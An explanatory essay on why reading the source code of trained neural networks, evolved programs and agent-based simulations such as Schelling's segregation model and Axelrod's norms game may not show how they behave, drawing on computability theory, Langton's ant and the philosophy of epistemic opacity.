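# Why source code may not explain a system whose behaviour comes from its training conditions

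## What does the source code of a trained or evolved system contain?

Source code is the text of instructions that people write for a computer to carry out. In most software, it determines what the software does, so someone who wants to know how a payroll program calculates overtime can find the lines that do it. Other programs set up a process that produces the behaviour. Examples include the script that trains a neural network, a simulator that evolves designs by copying and selection, and an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow local rules while the user observes the overall pattern. The results depend on the data, scores, surroundings, settings and random numbers that go into a run, and much of that may not appear in the source code.

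### Rules for playing and rules for learning to play

Tic-tac-toe is a convenient place to see the difference. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that three rules, ranked by importance, are enough for unbeatable play, although there are 255,168 possible games. A program of this kind might begin with "complete a line if you can" and, failing that, "block the opponent's line". Suppose the opponent has two marks in the top row with the third square free, and the program has no line of its own to complete. A reader who has never run the program knows that it will take the third square. (Hand-written code is not always so obliging, and no general method can settle from a program's text alone even whether it will ever stop.)

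In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine that learned to play the same game, using 304 matchboxes that each stood for one layout of the board. At first the machine chose its moves at random. As it played, a fixed procedure ruled out choices that had led to losses and strengthened choices that had led to wins. The wins and losses served as a reward, which is a score given to a system's actions or answers so that training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure needed no rule about blocking. If the machine learned to block, it did so because of the games it had played, and different opponents could have left it with different habits.

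A script that trains a neural network is much more like the matchbox procedure than the three rules. A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through many additions and multiplications. The weights are the numbers in this formula that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. The architecture is the fixed plan of how inputs, weights and outputs connect. The loss function is the formula that scores the network's errors, and training changes the weights to reduce that score. People write the architecture, the loss function and the method of adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves. Gyges makes the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* and adds that nobody can read a language model's training code and tell what poem the model will write.

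### A learner with one weight

The smallest case is easy to follow by hand. A learner predicts a number y from a number x by the formula y = wx, where w is its only weight. It starts at w = 0, takes a list of example pairs (x, y), and repeats one line:

w ← w − 0.1 · Σ(wx − y)x

The arrow means "replace w by". For each pair, wx − y is the error of the current prediction. The line multiplies each error by its x, adds up the results over all the pairs, and subtracts a tenth of the sum from w. That sum, Σ(wx − y)x, is the slope of a loss function, ½Σ(wx − y)², which is half the sum of the squared errors. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, so a small enough step in the opposite direction reduces the loss. This is gradient descent, and neural networks train by some version of it.

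Suppose the learner is trained on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). At w = 0 the errors are −2 and −4, the sum is (−2)(1) + (−4)(2) = −10, and w becomes 1. At w = 1 the errors are −1 and −2, the sum is −5, and w becomes 1.5. The next value is 1.75, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. The trained learner doubles any number it receives.

If the same program is given the pairs (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the first errors are 1 and 2, the sum is 5, and w becomes −0.5. It then becomes −0.75 and tends to −1. For an input of 3, the first learner outputs 6 and the second outputs −3, although their source code is identical.

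The program contains neither 2 nor −1. A reader can work out from it that if w settles, it settles at Σxy/Σx², but calculating that value requires the pairs. Whether w settles at all also depends on the pairs. Adding a third pair, (4, 8), to the first list makes w run 0, 4.2, −0.42, 4.66 and swing ever wider, even though the new pair lies on the same line as the other two. The sum is now larger, and a tenth of it overshoots the target. A step of a hundredth would fix this. The result also depends on the number of updates. If a user stops the original learner after three, the weight is 1.75 and the machine does not quite double its input.

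The pairs, the step size and the number of repeats are training conditions, which are everything outside the code that shapes the result of a run. These conditions are the data, rewards, the environment in which a system acts, parameter settings, length of run and random seed. The random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so fixes its "random" choices. The one-weight learner doesn't need a seed because it always starts at zero, but larger networks usually start from random weights.

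### Four things that people call "the code"

In conversation, "the code" of a trained system can mean the training program, the training conditions, the resulting weights, or the program that runs those weights. These are easy to tell apart in a model with one weight, w. The training program is the line that updates w, the conditions are the training pairs and settings, and the running program multiplies x by w. A user who has w and the multiplication can run the model without the training program or the conditions.

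Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete small language model into one Python file of about 200 lines, so the size of each part can be measured. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. This one learns from a list of first names, one character at a time, and then generates new names.

Most of the file is code for training the network. At each step it takes one name and has the network assign a probability to every possible next character. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next character, averaged over the name. There are 27 possibilities (26 letters and a marker for the boundary between names), so blind guessing gives a loss of log 27, or about 3.3, and perfect prediction gives 0. The program then computes the slope of the loss for every weight and moves each weight against its slope. It does this with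 a more elaborate version of the one-weight rule, in which the slope is averaged over recent steps and scaled by its recent size. Karpathy writes in the guide to the file that the loss falls from roughly 3.3 to 2.37 over 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on his laptop.

The file contains a web address for the data, a list of 32,033 names, but not the names themselves. The program downloads the list unless a file called input.txt is already in the same folder. If someone first saves a list of city names there as input.txt, the same program will generate city-like names. Karpathy says of swapping the data, "The rest of the code doesn't need to change." In *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, Kartones trained a reorganised version of the script on five-letter words from the novel *Dune*, and 4 of the 20 strings it generated were real words absent from the list.

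A default run uses one name per step for 1,000 steps, or about 3 per cent of the list. The random seed, 42, fixes the starting weights and the order of the shuffle, which determines which names are used.

Karpathy typed the seed, the step size and the number of steps into the source file, but they still count here as training conditions because changing them alters the result without changing the procedure. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, divides things differently. Its Open Source AI Definition separates code from information about the data and from parameters such as weights. Code includes the program that trains the model, the program that runs it, and the settings used in training.

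The finished model has 4,192 weights. A reader can calculate that number from the dimensions in the file, but only after learning how many different characters the data contain, because each additional character, such as an accented letter, adds 32 weights. The file does not contain the weights' trained values. The script does not save them either, so they stay in the computer's memory only until the run ends. Kartones wondered what the model still needs after training, and added an option to save the weights to disk and load them again.

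Besides the weights, generating names requires only a loop of about fifteen lines and the same description of the architecture that training uses. The loop uses the network to compute the probabilities of the next character, adjusts them to favour the likelier characters, draws one at random in proportion to the adjusted probabilities and adds it to the name. It repeats this until it draws the boundary marker or reaches the maximum length. The resulting names include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". No line in the file mentions consonants, but Karpathy remarks that the weights capture regularities of the data, for example that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that names rarely have three consonants in a row.

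### Larger models

A model can gain weights without gaining code. Kartones increased the name generator from 4,192 weights to 26,816 by changing three settings: the number of layers from one to two, the width from 16 to 32, and the number of attention heads (parts of the network that draw on earlier characters) from four to eight. Two more of Karpathy's teaching projects are far bigger. The repository *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a training loop and a model definition of about 300 lines each. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, lists the sizes for a small chat model that a user can train for about $100.

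| Model | Source code | Data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | about 200 lines | 32,033 names, of which a default run uses 1,000 | 4,192 |
| nanoGPT, reproducing GPT-2 | about 600 lines in its two main files | OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | 124 million |
| nanochat | about 8,000 lines | about 24 gigabytes of text, then some 589,000 further examples | about 561 million |

From the first row to the last, the code grows fortyfold and the number of weights grows about 134,000-fold. The line counts are not strictly comparable, since nanochat's 8,000 lines include a web interface and nanoGPT uses a library for work that the smallest model's code implements itself, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. The gap is part of why Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand such networks better through the code that makes them than through their weights.

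The larger projects also show that the parts are separable. The file that defines the model in nanoGPT can load weights from a new training run or the ones that OpenAI published. But the parts have to match. HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, trained a copy with 560,988,160 weights and put it online. During later adjustments, the weights stopped matching the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers for the network and back, and the published package then produced gibberish.

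Developers first train a chat model to continue text of every kind. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as example conversations. Karpathy describes this step as swapping the documents and continuing to train with the same algorithm. In nanochat, the last fine-tuning set has 21,400 examples, far less data than the 24 gigabytes used earlier. Developers may then add a round of training by reward, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

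Once the model is in use, its operator can steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions placed before the conversation. The model processes them as part of the text it continues. The system prompt is separate from the four parts above. It changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights or the source code, so a complete explanation of a chatbot's answer has to include it.

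### The counterparts in simulations

Programs that evolve their results have the same division under other names. Such a program keeps a population of variants, each perhaps a list of numbers describing a body or a strategy. It tests every variant, scores it with a fitness function, and uses the scores to select which variants to copy. The copies include small random changes, called mutations, and the cycle repeats. The weight w in the one-weight learner could also be evolved. In each cycle, the program would make ten copies of w with small random changes, then keep whichever value, among the copies and the original, has the smallest squared error on the pairs. With the first list of pairs, w would drift towards 2, and with the second towards −1, without the program computing a slope.

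In an evolved system, the source code contains the fitness function and the rules for copying and mutation. The conditions are the environment in which the variants live or compete, the mutation rate, the population size, the number of generations and the random seed. The surviving variants correspond to the weights of a trained system. A fitness function is usually short, and a reader can easily see that it favours, say, distance covered in ten seconds. Whether the winners cover that distance by walking, rolling or falling over depends on what the environment permits and which mutations occur.

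Unlike both of these, agent-based models need no score and no training. The code gives each actor its rule. For example, a simulated driver speeds up on an open road and brakes behind a slower car. The user supplies the starting positions, the parameters (how many cars, how hard they brake), the length of the run and the seed. The run leaves no finished product to use elsewhere, because the run is itself the behaviour. A traffic jam is an arrangement of all the cars at some moment. With few cars, one may never form, and with more there may be none at step 100 and a long one at step 1,000.

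## Why can reading a program fail to show what it will do?

A person may have a system's complete source code and still be unable to tell how it will behave, for any of three independent reasons: (1) the information that determines the behaviour is not in the code, (2) nobody can work out the outcome without running the process, or (3) the result is not in a form that people can read. A large neural network presents all three obstacles. The one-weight learner presents only the first, because a reader who has the training pairs can calculate where w settles, and the trained weight, 2, is easy to read.

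### Obstacle 1: the information is not in the code

Mathematicians measure the information in an object x by its description length, K(x), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of those strings has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

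For a trained network, this measure gives a bound:

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + a small term

To prove this, we put the shortest descriptions of the code, the data and the seed into one program, with a few extra lines that unpack them, run the training and print the weights. The shortest program that prints the weights cannot be longer than this one. The small term covers the length of the extra lines, the marks that show where each piece ends, and settings such as the step size.

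The source code of nanochat, a small chat model, takes up roughly 0.3 megabytes, assuming 40 characters a line. Its weights take up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, some 3,500 times as much. The training text is larger than the weights, and the seed is a few digits long.

File size alone proves little, however, because a large file can have a short description. Before the first training step, the network's random weights fill the same 1.1 gigabytes, yet the code and the seed reproduce every one of them. A better argument starts from what a trained network can do. Suppose that a model of this size correctly gives the birth dates of a million people when a user types their names. A date within a given century is one of about 36,500 and takes about 15 bits to specify, so the million dates amount to about 1.9 megabytes that nobody could derive from the names. Anyone with the weights and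 the short program that runs them could print the dates, so the weights must contain nearly that much information. A script of 0.3 megabytes is too short to be the source of it, and the only other candidate is the data. (The script also calls on libraries much larger than itself, and a strict account would count them as code. But the same libraries serve a model that learns from chess games, and they contain no list of birthdays.)

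The true figure may be far below this upper bound. If a user trains the one-weight learner on a million pairs (x, 2x), with random values of x and a small enough step, the data have a long description but the weight is still 2. The true figure can't be calculated in general, because no program computes K for every input, and a compression program gives only another upper bound. On some hardware the sum also needs another term, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the rounding, so identical code, data and seed can yield slightly different weights.

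Counting bits also leaves out how much depends on each bit. The code is a tiny share of the total, but a one-character error in it can keep the system from learning what it otherwise would from the data. If a programmer types a plus for the minus in the one-weight learner's update line, w goes from 0 to −1, then to −2.5, and keeps moving further from 2.

Some systems also make their own training data. Suppose that two of the matchbox machines had played each other, with a seeded random-number generator picking the moves. The code and the seed would have determined everything the machines learned, because no outside games would have entered the run. Someone reading the program would have all the information but would still not know how the machines play.

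### Obstacle 2: nobody can work out the outcome without a run

Alan Turing proved in a paper published in 1937 that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem: no method can take any program p and any input x and correctly determine whether p, started on x, will ever stop. If someone had written such a method as a program called *halts*, a second programmer could write *contrary*, which takes the text of a program p and uses *halts* to check whether p stops when its input is its own text. *contrary* then loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When *contrary* is run on its own text, it therefore loops if the answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will loop. *halts* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

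Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem covers every property that concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No general method can decide any such property. Take the property "prints the word *boo*", and suppose that a checker could detect it in any program. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, write a new program that first runs p on x with the output switched off and then prints *boo*. The new program prints *boo* exactly when p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For another property, replace the last line with any program that has it. (This works if a program that does nothing lacks the property. If it has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.)

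Both theorems concern a single method that must give the right answer for every program, so they do not prevent a reader from understanding a particular one. A reader can prove that the three-rule tic-tac-toe player blocks an open line, and that the one-weight learner approaches 2 on its first list of pairs. Automatic checkers also give useful answers about many programs, but in exchange they sometimes answer "don't know" or raise a false alarm.

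These theorems limit training scripts even less. The name generator microgpt trains for 1,000 steps and stops, so a user who has the names and the seed can settle any question about its final weights by running it. The trained model also stops after generating a limited number of characters, so Turing's argument does not rule out checking such a model completely. The obstacle for a larger model is the number of possible inputs. Even with only 27 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴³ different texts of 100 characters.

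### Langton's ant

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Chris Langton devised a program that shows how hard it can be to predict an outcome from a rule. An "ant" moves on an endless grid of white and black squares. On a white square, it turns left, paints the square black and moves forward one square. On a black square, it turns right, paints the square white and moves forward one square. The program needs no data or random numbers.

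The ant starts on an all-white grid, facing up. It turns left, paints the starting square black and moves one square to the left. The next three squares are white, so it turns left on each and paints it black. After four steps it is back at the start, having painted a two-by-two block black. The starting square is now black, so the ant turns right, paints the square white and moves one square to the right. The next three squares are white, and three more left turns bring it back to the start after eight steps. Six black squares now surround it, in a pattern that looks the same when rotated 180 degrees.

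Up to this point, a patient reader can trace the ant's path on squared paper. According to Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, in *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, the path stays more or less symmetric for about 500 steps and then looks random for about 10,000. Then the ant suddenly starts to build what researchers call a highway, repeating the same 104 steps for ever. Each repetition moves it two squares along each axis, so it travels diagonally. From then on its position is easy to predict. After a billion steps it will be about 19 million squares from the start along each axis.

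Lutfalla (2025) reports in *Sideways on the highways* that every simulation that started with a finite number of black squares seems to have ended in this same highway, but nobody has proved that all of them must. The regularity may not be typical of such rules, because Lutfalla also studied relatives of the ant that use more than two colours and found one that builds a highway from some finite starting patterns and an ever-growing rectangle from others. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a mathematician who had never seen the ant run could tell where it goes in the long term only by simulating it.

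Some of the ant's behaviour can still be proved from the rule without simulation. A theorem of Bunimovich and Troubetzkoy implies that the ant never stays inside a finite region, whatever the colours at the start. Since the ant turns at every step, its moves are alternately horizontal and vertical. Returning to a square takes an even number of moves, so the ant always enters a given square by the same kind of move. If it stayed in a finite region, it would visit some squares infinitely often, and one of these would be the rightmost in the topmost row that contains any. If the ant enters this square horizontally, then from some time on it must come from the left, and it leaves upwards or downwards according to the colour. But each visit flips the colour, so every second visit sends the ant up into a row that it should have stopped visiting. If it enters vertically, the same reasoning sends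 it out to the right. Both cases contradict the assumption that the ant stays in a finite region.

Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed that the ant's path can compute any circuit of logical operations if black squares are suitably arranged beforehand. With infinitely many squares prepared in advance, the ant can carry out any computation, so the halting problem implies that no general method can answer some questions about its path. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao suggest in *Ants on the highway* (2024) that this is why the ant is so hard to analyse. The lack of a general method does not prove that the run from a white grid has no shortcut, since that is only one particular start.

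On a finite grid, a long enough run answers every such question, but the work can still be out of reach. *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (2026) cites a result about the ant on a twisted torus, a finite grid whose opposite edges join up with an offset. Deciding whether the ant will visit almost all of the squares or almost none is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. (The technical term is PSPACE-hard, and "reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

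### Irreducibility, weak emergence and the coarse view

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after, say, a million steps faster than going through all million steps. The one-weight learner on its first list of pairs is reducible, because its weight after n updates is 2 − 2/2ⁿ. A reader can put n = 50 into that formula without working through the fifty updates.

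Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change together according to the states of their neighbours. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the rules with complex behaviour are irreducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, write that Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible.

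The philosopher Mark Bedau uses the same idea to define emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of them are. A connected pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly under this rule and throws off small travelling patterns called gliders. People ran the pattern to find out whether it would grow for ever, and it settled after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

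Weak emergence is compatible with full determinism. Everything in the Game of Life follows from the rule and the starting pattern, so anyone who has both can in principle predict the outcome by running a copy. Bedau insists that the definition does not depend on human weakness, since a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate. But his evidence about the R pentomino is that nobody knows a shorter way, which is a fact about human knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection by the philosopher Wilson, who holds that the notion only describes the state of human knowledge. The dispute changes little in practice for someone reading source code, who can't use a shortcut that nobody has found. It does affect what the reader can claim, because the statement "nobody can predict this without running it" is usually based only on the methods known so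 far.

These arguments also do not prove that a neural network's training run is irreducible, and the one-weight learner has an exact formula. If a particular run has no shortcut, a reader who wants to predict its result by simulation must train the network again with the same data and settings.

Israeli and Goldenfeld question how much follows from irreducibility, even where it holds. A person who asks about the weather does not want the position of every molecule, so they looked for coarse versions of the 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, gave each block a single value that discards some of the detail, and searched for a new rule that acts on the blocks. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarsening had to give exactly the same result as coarsening first and then running the new rule for one step.

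They found such a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. One is rule 146, whose output looks random. They divided the row into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A check by hand shows why this works. Under rule 146 a cell becomes 1 only if the three cells centred on it were 111, 100 or 001, so three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row. Long runs of 1s therefore lose one cell at each end at every step, whatever the cells around them do, and someone interested only in long runs can predict them exactly.

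This counters the view that a complex process is unpredictable in every respect, but its scope is limited. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 has been proved irreducible, but the only predictable coarse version of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial, since it reflects only the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. Their attempts failed for sixteen rules, including rule 30, and they do not know whether more computing power would have helped. A coarse version also leaves out detail, so a law about long runs in rule 146 does not help someone who needs to know about single cells.

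### Obstacle 3: the result is not in a form people can read

Now suppose the training run is over and the weights are on the reader's disk. The reader has all the information, but it is in the form of half a billion numbers.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual term for this, epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they involve too many calculations, too fast, for anyone to examine and justify each one. He borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule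 in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape where nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. People often need new terms like these to describe what a run of an agent-based model, such as Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, has produced.

Kathleen Creel objects to part of this account in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). She argues that speed is not the difficulty, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, and a person can examine the record afterwards. Size is one real difficulty. A network performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it produces. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about an hour to compute microgpt's probabilities for a single character, and more than fifteen years for nanochat's next word or part of a word. Creel's more important point is that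 finishing the calculation would not be enough. Someone who had done microgpt's arithmetic by hand would know that "a" was the most likely next letter, but might not know why, or which weights mattered.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people confuse when they ask for transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the written code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular data and hardware.

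A person can have any one of these without the others, and each reveals different faults. In one failure of structural transparency, cosmologists knew what calculation two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were meant to perform, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. Some courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and these often rely on past arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias. Creel points out that neither the algorithm nor the code reveals this, and that an investigator has to know how the data were produced.

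In a footnote, she adds a distinction that her scheme needs for trained systems, between the algorithm that guides the learning and the algorithm that the system learns. The script for microgpt gives a reader excellent functional and structural transparency about the learning. With the list of names and the seed, the reader can also have run transparency. But none of this reveals the rule by which the finished network chooses letters, if there is one short enough to state.

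A better method of analysis could reduce this obstacle, because Humphreys defines opacity as relative to a person and a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to recover the steps of a network's computation from its weights. However, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people looking. If he is right, more skilled readers would not remove it.

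### Does hand-written code explain itself?

Long before neural networks were common, the computer scientist Peter Naur denied that ordinary source code is clear to those who can read it. *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads of how the program solves its problem, and that the text is secondary. Naur's evidence includes a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A, which wrote the compiler, gave the full text and ample documentation to group B, which wanted to extend it. Group B was able and motivated, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the existing structure already had what was needed and the documentation discussed it at length. Group A saw the mistakes at once. Naur calls a program dead when the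 team that holds its theory has dissolved, even if computers still run it and get useful results.

Rice's theorem applies to hand-written programs too, and large ones can be opaque for the same reasons as any other program. Creel, following the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg, describes how the builders of climate models add "kludges", local fixes that make the model work but have no principled justification, until nobody can state the algorithm that the whole model carries out.

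But the compiler case differs from a trained network in two respects. First, group B had all the information that determined what the compiler did, and could have traced any translation line by line to the instructions responsible, but did not understand why the compiler was designed as it was. A reader of a training script lacks both that kind of understanding and the weights. Second, group B could ask group A. The people who write a training script have a theory of the script and can explain why they chose a particular loss function or step size, but they never had a theory of the weights, because they did not write them. A newcomer therefore has no earlier team whose understanding of the weights could be recovered.

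## How do agent-based simulations produce outcomes that no rule states?

The actors' rules in an agent-based model usually take up only a few lines, and anyone can read them. The main remaining obstacle is that running the program may be the only known way to find the result.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the best-known model of this kind in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He wrote 35 stars and 35 zeros on paper in random order. Each was content only if at least four of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind, and those that were discontented moved. He then applied the same idea to a two-dimensional area.

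*Schelling's Model*, a chapter of an online textbook from Runestone Academy, describes the usual computer version of the model. The houses of a town form a grid, and red and blue agents, in roughly equal numbers, occupy about 90 per cent of them. The program picks an agent at random and checks the eight surrounding houses. If too few neighbours share the agent's colour, the program moves the agent to an empty house. Then it picks another agent.

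Runestone Academy's *Segregation* reports a run in which an agent stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. At the start, the average agent shared its colour with 50 per cent of its neighbours. That average rose to 65 per cent after two steps and 76 per cent after ten. Agents that would have stayed with three neighbours of their own colour out of eight typically ended up with six or seven.

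The program has no line about segregation, and the rule does not require it. If the colours alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and the few empty houses are far apart and away from the edge, at least a third of every agent's neighbours share its colour. At a threshold of 30 per cent, therefore, nobody ever moves.

A random start is different because some agents are outnumbered from the beginning, and each move can cause others. Suppose a blue agent has three blue neighbours out of eight, or 37.5 per cent. If one of the three leaves, the share falls to two out of seven, or 28.6 per cent, and the agent will move too. Its departure lowers the blue share for neighbouring blue agents and raises the red share for neighbouring red agents, making the red agents less likely to leave. Mixed areas therefore tend to lose whichever colour is scarcer there, while agents surrounded by their own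 colour stay put. This explains the direction of the change, but not the figure of 76 per cent.

### Threshold and empty space

A natural guess is that more demanding agents produce a more segregated town. Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, checked this by running a variant of the model at every threshold that makes a difference and at many vacancy rates. In their variant, contented agents also move from time to time, provided the new house is acceptable. *Space Matters* (2018), which examines how starting layouts affect such models, summarises their results by the share of like neighbours that an agent requires:

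| Like neighbours required | Empty houses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| under 25% | any share | no segregation |
| over 70% | under 20% | frozen: agents are discontented but have nowhere acceptable to go |
| over 50% | over 65% | one-colour groups with wide empty spaces between them |
| settings between these | settings between these | one-colour districts side by side |

In a town with few empty houses, the most demanding agents stay mixed. Segregation also changes abruptly as tolerance rises. When Gauvin and colleagues raised the agents' tolerance at a low vacancy rate, their measure of segregation, which runs from 0 to 1, jumped from almost 0 to about 1 at one value and fell back at a higher one. Someone who tried only two or three settings could easily miss these changes.

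Modellers call this kind of exploration a parameter sweep, and it is their standard reply to the objection that a single run proves little. A sweep records the outcomes at many settings, so a reader can look them up without running the simulation. But the number of settings rises steeply with the number of parameters. With ten values for each parameter, two parameters need 100 settings and ten parameters need ten billion, before any repeats with new seeds.

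A sweep also covers only what the modeller thought to vary. *Space Matters* tried starting layouts with uneven population density, and found several settings where the result was as sensitive to the layout as to the parameters. Another implementation, *The Schelling model of segregation*, shows that the outcome can change dramatically with how a household judges a prospective new home, which is set by a line of code rather than a parameter.

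### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Joshua Epstein, who builds artificial societies on computers, holds that social scientists cannot explain how a pattern arises without growing it. To do this, they write plausible rules for individuals, run them and check whether the pattern appears. If it does, he considers the rules only a candidate explanation.

The objection is that different sets of rules can produce the same pattern. Schelling warned that observers usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall result. A segregated town may arise because people prefer their own colour, because they accept a mixture but refuse to be a small minority, because everyone wants to live in the same district and only one group can afford it, or because of organised exclusion. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and sorting by income, and he conceded that the mechanism he studied might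 rank third in importance. *The Schelling Model (2012)* calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began.

Ecologists who build such models have a partial remedy called pattern-oriented modelling, which requires one set of rules to reproduce several observed patterns at once. Rules based on preference and rules based on income may both produce a segregated map, but they differ in whether households with equal incomes end up living together. They may also differ in how fast a mixed district changes, and Schelling noted that mixed areas in American cities rarely stayed mixed for as long as a resident needed to pay off a house. Each additional pattern eliminates some candidate rules, but nobody can show that the remaining rules are the only ones that would reproduce all the patterns.

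### A norm that held for a hundred generations

*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, a 1986 paper by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, uses a simulation to study how a group can keep its members to a norm without a central authority. Each of 20 agents has a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. Once a round, every agent gets a chance to break the norm, and the program randomly draws S, the probability that any given other agent would see the offence. The agent breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than S. It then gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. An agent that sees the offence punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. For each punishment, the offender loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

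After four rounds, agents that scored well above the average leave two copies, those well below it leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional mutations. Axelrod ran five simulations of 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse because punishing others lowers an agent's own score. He then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punish those who saw an offence and let it pass. The norm held in all five new runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent offences if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

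Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rewrote both models from the published description and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed the collapse in the first model. In the metanorm model, the norm was almost always in force after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. They also proved that the starting conditions do not affect the long-run proportions, because mutation can turn any population into any other.

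Some algebra explains why the norm is fragile. Suppose that every agent always punishes. An offender expects 3 points minus 9 for each of the 19 others who sees the offence, or 3 − 171S. Each of the others expects −1 − 2S, because it loses a point and may have to pay for punishing. The offender comes out ahead if

3 − 171S > −1 − 2S, that is, if S < 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent.

Selection depends on how agents score relative to one another, so it drives boldness down until offences become very rare. While nobody offends, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, and it can drift up or down by chance as the program copies agents. If it drifts low enough before the next offence, forgiving agents score higher than punishers, boldness becomes an advantage again, and the norm collapses.

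All of this follows from the rules, but no rule gives the odds that the drift will go far enough. Boldness and vengefulness each take eight values, so an agent has 64 possible strategies and a population of 20 has 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible states. Galan and Izquierdo could not calculate the long-run probabilities over so many states, so they estimated them from long runs of the simulation. Axelrod, who designed the rules, would also have had to run the simulation, and in 1986 he lacked the computing power for runs that long.

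Other changes reversed the conclusion much sooner. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the payoff losses from metanorm punishment to a tenth for both punisher and punished, which they thought more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed quickly when the program chose parents by comparing random pairs of agents and copying the better one. Raising the reward for an offence from 3 to 10 instead made the norm hold in almost all runs. By the same algebra, this is probably because the limit on S rises to 11/169, offences happen more often where others can see them, and agents that fail to punish are more likely to be caught.

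A million generations may be irrelevant to a real society, whose own rules would change long before then. Galan and Izquierdo answer that the model does not specify how long a generation lasts, and that whether metanorms can *sustain* a norm is a question about the long run. The objection applies less to their results with other payoffs and selection rules, because those changes take effect early.

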